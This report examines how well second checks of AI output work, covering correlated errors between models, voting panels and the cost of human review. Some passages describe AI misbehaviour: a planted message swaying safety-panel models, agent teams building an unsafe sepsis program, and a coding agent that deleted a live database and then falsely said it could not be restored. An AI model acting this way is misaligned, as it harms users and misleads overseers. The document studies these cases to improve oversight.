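Even GPT-5.4 found only about 40% of the planted errors. The scores somewhat understate the reviewers' performance, because real faults that nobody had planted counted as false alarms. Song mainly compared the other arrangements with Claude reviewing only the draft in a fresh session. Only the second round in the same session differed significantly from that baseline, and it did worse. A fresh session alone made little difference here.

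### Models and their own mistakes

Planted errors can't show how a model treats its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open models and questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then judged in a fresh session whether its answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

Some models accept almost any answer, and some errors are more convincing than others. To account for this, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the model has the same training and tends to find the same answer plausible.

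Another option is to have the model solve the problem again without seeing the first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. A narrower question worked better. When the two answers disagreed, the model had to name a visible detail that would distinguish them, then look for that detail in a new session without seeing either answer. This overturned 2,809 wrong acceptances but also 1,064 correct ones.

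Repeating the review did little to help. After five rounds of feedback and revision, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the reviewer's approval. At most 6% ended up correct. Medical images are an unusually hard test, and the reviewer accepted wrong answers much less often on everyday pictures. Still, if the same model writes and reviews, a workflow that repeats until the reviewer approves can end with a wrong answer.

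### Why different models make the same mistakes

Using another company's model removes only some of this overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

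This measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the correlation r used earlier describes how often two checkers fail on the same case. It matters when an organisation has a second model answer the question separately and compares the answers. Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong and the second gets 50 of those wrong too. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the comparison misses 30 errors. If each model picked at random among three wrong options, it would miss about 17.

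Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On the smaller one, the company effect was only 2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, after allowing for company and architecture. Perhaps most questions that good models still get wrong have one very tempting wrong answer. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key.

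Shared errors also distort grading. If a model marks other models' work against its own answers, it counts a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. An organisation that uses a strong model to estimate a weaker one's error rate will therefore tend to underestimate it.

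### When a second model helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. One model solves a problem and another accepts or rejects the solution. After a rejection, the solver tries again. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The researchers therefore define

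verifier gain = checker's precision − solver's accuracy

Suppose the solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the checker accepts 54 of those 60 answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 54 ÷ 66, or 82%, which is 22 points above the solver's 60% accuracy. If the checker accepted the same 54 right answers but 28 of the wrong ones, its precision would be 54 ÷ 82, or 66%, a gain of 6 points.

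Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from another family did. The more the checker's solutions resembled the other model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, possibly because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3, one such family, but in 1–2% of answers from two older families.

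Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A reviewer can check a completed sudoku by looking along its rows, columns and boxes, but has to know the law to check which article of it applies.

Song found that GPT-5.4's advantage over Claude in a fresh session, 32.3% against 28.6%, was not statistically significant, but with only 30 pieces of work, the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The kind of error probably does more to explain the apparent contradiction with Lu and colleagues' result. They used solvers' genuine mistakes, which a similar model is prone to accept as correct. Claude had deliberately planted the errors in Song's experiment, so it was not particularly likely to accept them when reviewing the work. The experiment therefore mostly measures each reviewer's general ability and provides little evidence about whether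 a writer and its reviewer share blind spots.

The reviewer's quality explains some of the remaining difference in scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below Claude even though it came from a different company than the model whose work it reviewed, so that independence did not make up for weaker reviewing ability.

The studies' results agree more closely when two reviews are combined. One fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. Part of that improvement came from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair (52% of errors against 57%, on the pieces where every review succeeded). The two models also tended to miss the same errors. They found 35 errors in common, compared with about 24 expected if their reviews were independent,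 which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their misses.

Claude in a fresh session did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code, but GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials, with an F1 of 42% against 25%. A different model can also add its own false alarms. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to reflect gaps in their knowledge, most often when they reported that a real feature or tool did not exist. Giving the reviewer current documentation might prevent many of these, although Song did not test that.

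### Panels that vote

Models on a larger panel can also make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine models from seven developers were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from one dataset, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

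Keeping only the best model from each developer slightly reduced the effective number of votes. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was a Claude and a Gemini model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models provided fewer than three effective votes.

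*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote still did much better than the average member, which scored about 0.75. As with AI-written programs, voting is therefore useful mainly when nobody knows which model is best. Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

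### One message that misleads the whole panel

Panel members can also lose their independence if they all read the same message just before voting. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open models whether texts were unsafe. When each model judged alone, the majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless texts. Hu and Qu then showed every model a message in which six invented colleagues each gave the wrong answer. With that message, the majority flagged every harmless text, including a question about how to gut a fish.

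Some of the increase had nothing to do with the colleagues' opinions. When the invented colleagues all abstained, the panel still flagged 43% of harmless texts, so being asked again, or seeing that others were present, was enough to make the models more cautious. Compared with that control, the misleading message barely raised the share of harmful texts the panel missed, from 6.3% to 7.7%. In this setting, group pressure mainly caused false stops. When the message pushed models toward "unsafe", they switched about 75% of the time, but when it pushed them toward "safe", they switched only 17% of the time.

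A supposed senior reviewer could also lead models to miss harmful texts. When this reviewer called a harmful text safe, one model gave up its correct verdict 99% of the time, while two others never did. Among newer commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 8–20% of harmless texts after the colleagues' message, and GPT-5.4-mini on 12–58%. In the one model with enough cases to measure, telling it afterwards to think independently reversed fewer than half of the changed verdicts.

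Panels receive shared messages in ordinary use, such as a summary or the record of an earlier discussion. It is safer to collect each model's verdict before it sees any of the others, as with human approvers. Hu and Qu recommend testing panels with the same context they will have in use, because measuring each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed this failure.

### An outside check on a close vote

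A check that draws on different evidence should help a panel more than adding another similar model would. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, a reply to Kohli, tested this on a panel of seven models that judged whether 3,241 programs were correct. Shu replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, although the effective number of votes did not improve (2.61 before, 2.57 after).

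The improvement came entirely from 4–3 votes, the only ones where changing one of the seven votes can reverse the decision. These made up 16.2% of the total, and accuracy on them rose by 11.2 points, which works out to the overall gain of 1.8 points. Shu's other main setups raised accuracy on the closest votes by 10 to 23 points. In one case, four of the seven models rejected a correct program that used a short formula to count numbers starting or ending in 1. One of the four had worked out a different, mistaken formula. The program passed the tests, and changing that model's vote reversed the decision.

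However, 370 of the panel's 569 errors came on votes that a single ballot could not change. The panel's accuracy reached 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote on the majority side, but the test result alone was right 87.6% of the time and the best single model 87.2%. The tests had an unusual advantage because they came from the same set that defined whether a program was correct, so a failed test proved that the program was faulty. An organisation with such a test should reject any program that fails it instead of giving the test one vote in seven.

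### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

AI agents increasingly split up jobs and review one another's work. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams met business goals better than a single agent but kept less closely to the standards of behaviour that developers train into their models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reason.

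In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it among eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less.

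On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. A company can't predict how a team of agents will behave from testing a single agent or from the team's results on another task.

The researchers had another Claude model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Accounting for these differences removed 84% of the sepsis gap, although the connection was weaker for the recommender. The model could see how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, but it had to support each label with a quotation.

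Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. It resembles social loafing in people, though the cause may be different. An agent that keeps to its assigned part is following instructions, which is usually what its user wants. This becomes a problem when no agent is assigned responsibility for overall safety.

Adding reviewers did not reliably solve this. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level on the sepsis task. It also worked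 for most models on the recommender task, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Still, it is fairly clear that somebody has to test the finished program and have the authority to change it, because reviewers who each check one part can approve eight sound parts that together make an unsafe program.

### Sending disagreements to a person

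Disagreement among models is a useful warning of possible error, although their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. On Kohli's first dataset, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. Sending every split vote to a person would have meant referring 681 of the 1,000 items, including 251 of the panel's 280 errors, though the dataset deliberately included many items that people find ambiguous.

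A narrower rule, which refers only the 4–3 votes to a person, saves work but misses more errors. In Shu's main experiment, it would have sent 16% of the programs to a person. These contained 35% of the panel's errors, about twice as many as the same number of randomly chosen programs would contain.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper signal that doesn't require a second answer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each possible next token a probability. A second model reads the first one's answer, and the method calculates how surprising that model finds it:

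surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T)

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the second model gives to the answer's T tokens. If it gives both tokens of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, the score is 2. If it gives the first token 0.5 but the second only 0.02, the score is 10. The organisation would send the answers with the highest scores to a person.

A second model can catch errors about which the first model is confident. In the researchers' example, one model states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and another gives that year a low probability. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a broad test of knowledge, scoring answers by how improbable they were under the second model achieved 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59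 for the first model's own uncertainty. On some trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty was the better guide. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones, and more accurate models may be less likely to give each other's wrong answers a low probability.

As with arbitration, sending a person only the cases where the models disagree misses the errors that all the models share, so a person also has to check some of the cases where they agree. On Kohli's first dataset, the nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. A person checking a random 100 of the 319 would have found about nine errors.

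## What second checks cost and when they pay

An organisation pays for a second check on every decision, although most decisions are already right. In the example of 10,000 decisions with 100 harmful ones, 9,900 of the second checks can't prevent any harm. The second check is worth having only if the harmful decisions it catches would have cost more than all the checking and the sound decisions it wrongly stops.

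### What goes into the cost

Reviewers' time is usually the most visible cost. In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) put the staff cost of one person reading one mammogram in British breast screening at £25.11, and the cost of an AI reading at £5.91. Only £2.02 of the AI cost is the licence fee. The other £3.89 covers computer systems, governance and the staff who introduce and oversee the AI.

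A false stop can cost much more than a reading. If readers recall a healthy woman, she may need an ultrasound scan at £68 and a biopsy at £373 or more, which together cost as much as about 18 human readings. Arbitration is also expensive per case because it takes senior people and often discussion.

The harm from delay is harder to estimate because it depends on the decision. When Kelly and colleagues ran an AI alongside normal screening in London, its reading was typically ready about 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took about two days. A two-day wait hardly matters for a routine screening result, but a shop could not make customers wait that long for someone to review a card payment.

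Building a second system costs roughly the same whether it checks a thousand decisions or a million, so it is easier to justify for a busy service. A checking program that costs $40,000 to write adds $1 to the cost of each decision if it handles 10,000 a year for four years.

### The break-even point

A second check pays when

harm avoided > cost of checking + cost of added false stops

Suppose each check costs $5 and each false stop $20 (both figures are invented). Checking all 10,000 decisions a second time costs $50,000. If the two checkers are independent, the second catches nine more harmful decisions and adds 470 false stops, which cost about $9,400. The total is $59,400, so the second check saves money if each harmful decision it catches would have cost more than about $6,600.

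If the checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches only 4.5 more harmful decisions and adds 235 false stops. The reading still costs $50,000, and the break-even rises to about $12,200.

The general formula for the break-even harm, H, is

H = [c + (1 − h)(1 − r)·q(1 − q)·F] ÷ [h(1 − r)·p(1 − p)]

where c is the cost of a check, F the cost of a false stop and h the share of decisions that are harmful. Each checker misses a share p of harmful decisions and wrongly stops a share q of sound ones, and r is the correlation between the two checkers' errors, assumed to be the same for both kinds.

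At r = 0.5, reading accounts for about $11,100 of the break-even and false stops for about $1,045. Correlation raises only the reading part, because the second checker reads just as much but catches less, while added false stops fall in proportion to the catches. Raising the cost of a false stop from $20 to $500, which is closer to the price of a biopsy, would raise the break-even to about $37,200.

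A second check also becomes harder to justify as the AI gets better. If one decision in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 100, the break-even at r = 0.5 would be about $122,000, because the reviewer would read the same number of decisions to find a tenth as many errors.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worth doing when the reviewer can decide how long to look. In one example, an error costs 600 minutes of work if it gets out and 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average. Another minute of checking is then worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above

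5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

A reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate should keep looking until the remaining risk falls to 0.85%. If the risk starts below that, checking isn't worth it. A better AI therefore saves reviewing time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through, until it is too accurate to be worth checking. This assumes that a longer search always finds a bit more, but a reviewer with nine figures to compare eventually runs out of things to check.

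In Lijo's model, overestimating the AI's reliability is worse than underestimating it. When errors are common enough to be worth checking for either way, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including losses from errors that get through, compared with about seven minutes for one who thinks it is ten times less reliable.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which compared nine figures in short financial briefs with the companies' official filings. The reviewer was told to count each comparison as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In one test, 30% did. The reviewer missed no errors when Lijo gave it the true rate, but when it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer comparisons per brief,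 and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Skipping those comparisons saved 21 minutes per brief, while the missed errors lost an average of 135 minutes per brief.

The reviewer's arithmetic was reasonable, but it used a false error rate. Telling it to treat that rate as unverified made hardly any difference. The experiment tested only one model, using planted errors, so people may react differently. Still, an organisation that drops its checks because of a supplier's accuracy figure risks the same mistake.

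### Replacing a reader or adding one

The most detailed cost studies come from breast screening. Hill and Roadevin simulated 100,000 British women invited to screening from age 50, using accuracy results from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They counted a change as good value if it cost less than £20,000 per QALY.

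| Who reads the mammogram | Lifetime cost per woman invited, compared with two people | QALYs gained per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | £31 less | 0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two people and AI | £73 more | 0.00023 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 0.00009 | 1,535 |

Adding an AI to two human readers gave the best health results but cost about £317,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), about 16 times the cost-effectiveness threshold, because the third reader had little left to find. Compared with one person and an AI, two people and an AI prevented 15 more deaths per 100,000 women and cost £104 more per woman, or roughly £690,000 for each additional death prevented.

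An American model produced a similar result. Most US mammograms have only one reader, so an AI there is usually an added check. Andersen, Kunst and Richman, in *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, simulated screening every two years from age 40 to 74, with and without a product called Saige-Dx. For every 1,000 women, the AI prevented 49 false positives and 0.13 deaths over a lifetime and raised costs by $936,430, or about $303,000 per QALY. It was not cost-effective at a limit of $100,000 per QALY in 98% of simulations. The added cost would have to fall by about two-thirds to meet that limit with the same health gain.

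The British and American results on the cost-effectiveness of AI in screening look much less contradictory when AI that replaces a paid reader is separated from AI that is added to the existing readers. Replacing a reader can save money even if the AI barely improves detection. If the AI replaces nobody, the health gains alone must justify its whole cost.

Replacing a person with AI saves more money when the person's work costs more. In *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, Wild, Yi and colleagues also modelled the English programme but put the cost of a human reading at £4.83, about a fifth of Hill and Roadevin's figure. They put an AI reading at £4.72, so replacing a human reading with an AI one saves only 11 pence per screen. They nevertheless estimated a saving of £8.19 per woman and a health gain 11 times Hill and Roadevin's. Most of the benefit in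 their model must therefore come from greater accuracy, whereas Hill and Roadevin's saving seems to come mainly from cheaper reading.

Wild and colleagues also calculated that the highest price worth paying for the AI ranged from £1.37 to £162.61 per screen, depending partly on the AI's accuracy and partly on whether the additional cancers it finds would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen (interval cancers). If not, a more sensitive AI is worth less, because the health service pays to treat more women without preventing later cancers. The MASAI trial's result on interval cancers was too uncertain to settle this.

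### Whether to keep a human reader

On Hill and Roadevin's figures, keeping one person alongside the AI costs £128 more per woman than using the AI alone and adds 0.0001 QALYs, worth £2 at their threshold. The human reader looks like better value when the benefit is counted in deaths prevented, at 29 per 100,000 women, or about £440,000 each. Preventing those deaths adds few QALYs in the model, probably in part because it gives less weight to years of life far in the future.

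AI alone was the best value in every simulation at the £20,000 threshold. This supports removing people less strongly than it seems to, because the simulations give much better evidence that AI alone is cheap than that it is as good as two people. Its estimated health effect ranged from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman to a gain of 0.00094, so the model can't exclude harm. AI alone still came out ahead because even the largest estimated loss is worth only £15 at that threshold, far less than the £160 saving.

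The accuracy data are a larger problem. The ScreenTrustCAD panel rejected more than 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, so the accuracy credited to AI alone probably reflects a good deal of human judgement that a service without human readers would lack.

Using AI alone to read breast cancer scans can cost more than using two radiologists. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) assumed that AI alone correctly clears 89.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.4% for two radiologists and 96.8% for one radiologist with an AI. Among 10,000 simulated women, AI alone produced 4,097 false positives, and two radiologists produced 1,761. Compared with two radiologists, AI alone cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars (SGD) more, while one radiologist with an AI saved SGD 316,000. AI alone also saved little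 on radiologists' time, since removing both of them cut the price of a scan only from SGD 110 to SGD 80.

AI alone did find more cancers in that model, 372 compared with 343, and each extra QALY cost about SGD 18,700. Goh and colleagues call the pairing the most cost-effective option, but their simulations favour AI alone when the acceptable price is above about SGD 40,000 per QALY, and they set that price at about SGD 50,000. The British and Singaporean models can therefore both support removing human readers, the British one because it saves money and the Singaporean one because it improves health, though with many more false alarms.

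The AI's specificity had the largest effect on the Singapore results. A service could measure its AI's specificity before removing anyone by recording what the AI would have done without a panel to filter its flags.

Hill and Roadevin also assumed that the AI's accuracy would not change. In the London test, the AI initially flagged more than twice as many women as the first readers did, and comparing the two sets of results made the problem easier to recognise. A service that stopped using human readers entirely would lose that comparison. Having a person read a random 5% of mammograms would cost about £1.26 per screen, much less than a second reading of every mammogram, but it would take a long time to reveal a small rise in missed cancers.

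### Time spent checking AI's work

The evidence from offices is much thinner. *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models, includes estimates of how long the tasks take to do and to review. Lijo reports that, for a selected group of tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do one and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If someone reviews every attempt, even an instant and perfect model could make the work only about 3.7 times faster.

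For GPT-5, a much older model than today's best, Lijo estimates a gain of 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on how much of the unsatisfactory work needs redoing. *GDPval* (2025) uses working times the experts reported themselves and reviewing times from people grading the output. Someone about to send the work to a client might take longer than the graders, to check it more thoroughly, or less time, if they know the subject well.

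A 109-minute review costs €58 at €32 an hour, a rate that researchers used for the European Commission. The $5 spent on each check in the running example would buy only about nine minutes. If 109-minute reviews caught no more errors than the $5 check, the break-even at r = 0.5 would rise to about €130,000 per harmful decision, assuming each false stop costs €20. Reviews that long suit a few large pieces of work better than thousands of routine decisions.

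Measurements of code review are also limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools. Lijo's analysis of 230 of their tasks found that programmers spent 14.9 minutes fixing a change after a reviewer's comments when AI was allowed, and 9.7 minutes when it was not. The difference may be due to chance, and the figures leave out the reviewer's time. The tools have improved considerably since.

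Using an AI can save little time compared with the time needed to fix its mistakes. In an experiment Lijo discusses, researchers gave consultants a task on which they expected GPT-4 to do badly. Consultants who used it after a short introduction to prompting finished in 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got the right answer. Those without it took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Using the AI saved 11.5 minutes but added 0.245 wrong answers per person, so it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes. A careful second check might have changed that result, but the experiment didn't include one.

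*AI Debt* (2026) argues that the burden of unchecked AI output often falls on the judges, teachers, clients and colleagues who receive it. *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), from CERIAS, a computer-security centre at Purdue University, cites a survey in which each case of poor AI-generated work took up nearly two hours of the recipient's time. The respondents estimated this figure, so it is less reliable than a timed study. Even so, a department that counts only its own time will set the break-even point for a second check too high and check too little.

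### What the EU expected compliance to cost

The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) estimated the cost of the AI Act's planned requirements before the EU adopted the Act. The researchers listed the activities each requirement would involve, assigned them standard times, and multiplied by €32 an hour. The requirement on training data, for example, came to about 86 hours, or €2,763. Companies said €32 was too low, but those companies operated in richer countries, and the researchers kept the EU average.

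Human oversight, training data, record-keeping, information for users, and accuracy and robustness together cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance.

That estimate is useful for budgeting the paperwork and design work, but of little use for budgeting the review of individual decisions. The researchers scaled costs to the value of the AI system, using €170,000 as a typical unit, rather than to the number of decisions it makes. A company that made 10,000 decisions a year and paid €5 for a second check on each would spend €50,000 on those checks alone, well above the estimate for all five requirements. The researchers also worked from an earlier policy paper, so their figures should not be read as the price of the Act's two-person rule.

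### Machine checks get cheaper, but people don't

The price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

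AI prices fall at widely varying rates. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on what researchers measured. Test questions are also easier to price than real work, where a model may need several attempts or a long case file.

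The cost of human review is not falling at a comparable rate, and some reviewers are becoming scarcer. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the UK, which could reach 39% by 2029. The cost gap between machine and human checks will therefore probably keep widening.

In the running example, replacing the $5 human check with a 5-cent machine check would cut the cost of checking from $50,000 to $500. If the machine made the same errors as the person it replaced, the break-even at r = 0.5 would drop from about $12,200 to $1,160. A further 13-fold price cut would lower it only to about $1,050, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from false stops, so reducing those would save far more than finding a cheaper model.

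If checking were completely free, the break-even would be $1,045 whatever the correlation, although a more correlated checker would still add less protection.

Other expenses don't depend on the price of computing. In British breast screening, the £3.89 for computer systems, governance and staff would remain even if the AI licence were free. A company's total bill can also rise while unit prices fall, because people use more AI. Uber spent its 2026 AI coding budget in four months, according to CERIAS.

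### Checking only some decisions

An organisation can reduce the cost of a human check by using it only where an error is likely or expensive. Suppose a risk score identifies a tenth of the 10,000 decisions that contains 60 of the 100 harmful ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the costs divide as follows:

| | All 10,000 | Riskiest 1,000 | Other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful decisions caught | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
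| Cost of checking | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Cost of added false stops | $4,700 | $450 | $4,250 |
| Break-even harm per decision | $12,200 | $2,000 | $27,400 |

The average combines two very different groups, the riskiest tenth of decisions and the rest. If each harmful decision costs $15,000, checking every decision yields a net gain of about $12,800 over checking none. Checking only the riskiest tenth gains about $35,000, because checking the rest costs more than it saves. Checking the rest as well becomes worthwhile when each harmful decision costs more than $27,400.

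The threshold should depend on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. At these prices, a check pays for itself when the chance of a $20,000 error is above about 0.6%, or when the chance of a $2,000 error is above 6%. A large payment to a long-standing supplier may therefore deserve a check more than a suspicious $30 refund. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) gives similar advice for experienced staff, whose time is the scarcest, but offers no data on how well it works.

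In the MASAI trial, only the mammograms with the highest AI scores got two readers. Screening services could also use each woman's risk to decide how often to invite her. Hill, Roadevin and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening*, estimated that the best schedule of this kind would be worth £60 million to £85 million to the UK programme, counting both money and health.

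The calculation depends on the accuracy of the risk score. If the AI that makes the decisions also scores their risk, its high-confidence errors will tend to get low risk scores and go unchecked. The hardest cases may also be concentrated in the riskiest tenth, which could make the two reviewers' errors more correlated there and raise the $2,000 figure.

Random sampling can test the score. A sample of 2,000 from the other 9,000 decisions should contain about nine harmful ones if the score works as described, or about 20 if it is no better than chance. Checking the sample at $5 per decision costs $10,000, though finding every harmful decision in it would probably take a more thorough and expensive review.

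Sampling catches few individual mistakes, since a 5% sample leaves 95% of them unexamined. It works better against repeated abuse. An employee who submits 20 false payments has a 64% chance of having at least one sampled at that rate, and the risk may deter them from submitting the first.

Sampling can also show when an organisation may stop checking altogether. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below a given limit, it needs about three divided by that limit in thorough audits, all finding no errors. In Lijo's example, with a limit of 0.85%, that means 352 clean drafts. The drafts have to be from the same kind of work, and it would be sensible to restart the count when the supplier replaces the model.

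One of the checks in Lijo's experiment could have been dropped. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 20 briefs, and Sonnet compared every figure in them and corrected nothing. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku had made no errors in 140 briefs, so its error rate was very probably below 2.1%. A full check would have been worth its cost only if the rate were at least 4.5%, and about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show that it was lower. The sums were tiny, though, since the experiment's 540 or so sessions were worth only $9.27 at list prices. When a machine check is that cheap and a delay does no harm, there is little reason to hurry to remove it.

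### Making mistakes easier to undo

It is sometimes cheaper to limit the damage from a wrong decision than to look for it in advance. Suppose a wrong payment costs $15,000 once the money is gone, but only $500 if the company can cancel it within a day. If the recipient, the customer or an automatic comparison with the accounts reveals 90% of errors within that day, the average harm is

0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $15,000 = $1,950

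That is just below the $2,000 break-even for checking the riskiest tenth, so a $5 human check would now cost more than it saves even for those decisions. The company would instead have to wait one day. For a supplier's invoice, the delay may cost less than the check, but it may be unacceptable for an urgent payment.

Limits on size work similarly. A company can let an AI agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, as long as it also limits the daily total, since many small mistaken refunds could add up to a large loss. Engineers can apply a software change to 1% of customers first and see whether anything breaks. Neither method requires predicting which decision will be wrong, but both depend on someone noticing the damage while it is still small.

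The organisation also has to know that it can undo the action. CERIAS describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database and then reported that restoring it was impossible. The user tried anyway, and it worked. It would have been worse if the agent had wrongly reported that the database could be restored, so a company should test its backups before it relies on them to skip a check.

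Some harms remain after a decision is reversed. Angela Lipps spent months in jail after a false face match, and her release could not undo that. For decisions like her arrest, a second check costs little compared with the harm, and the money is better spent on evidence that could prove the first answer wrong.
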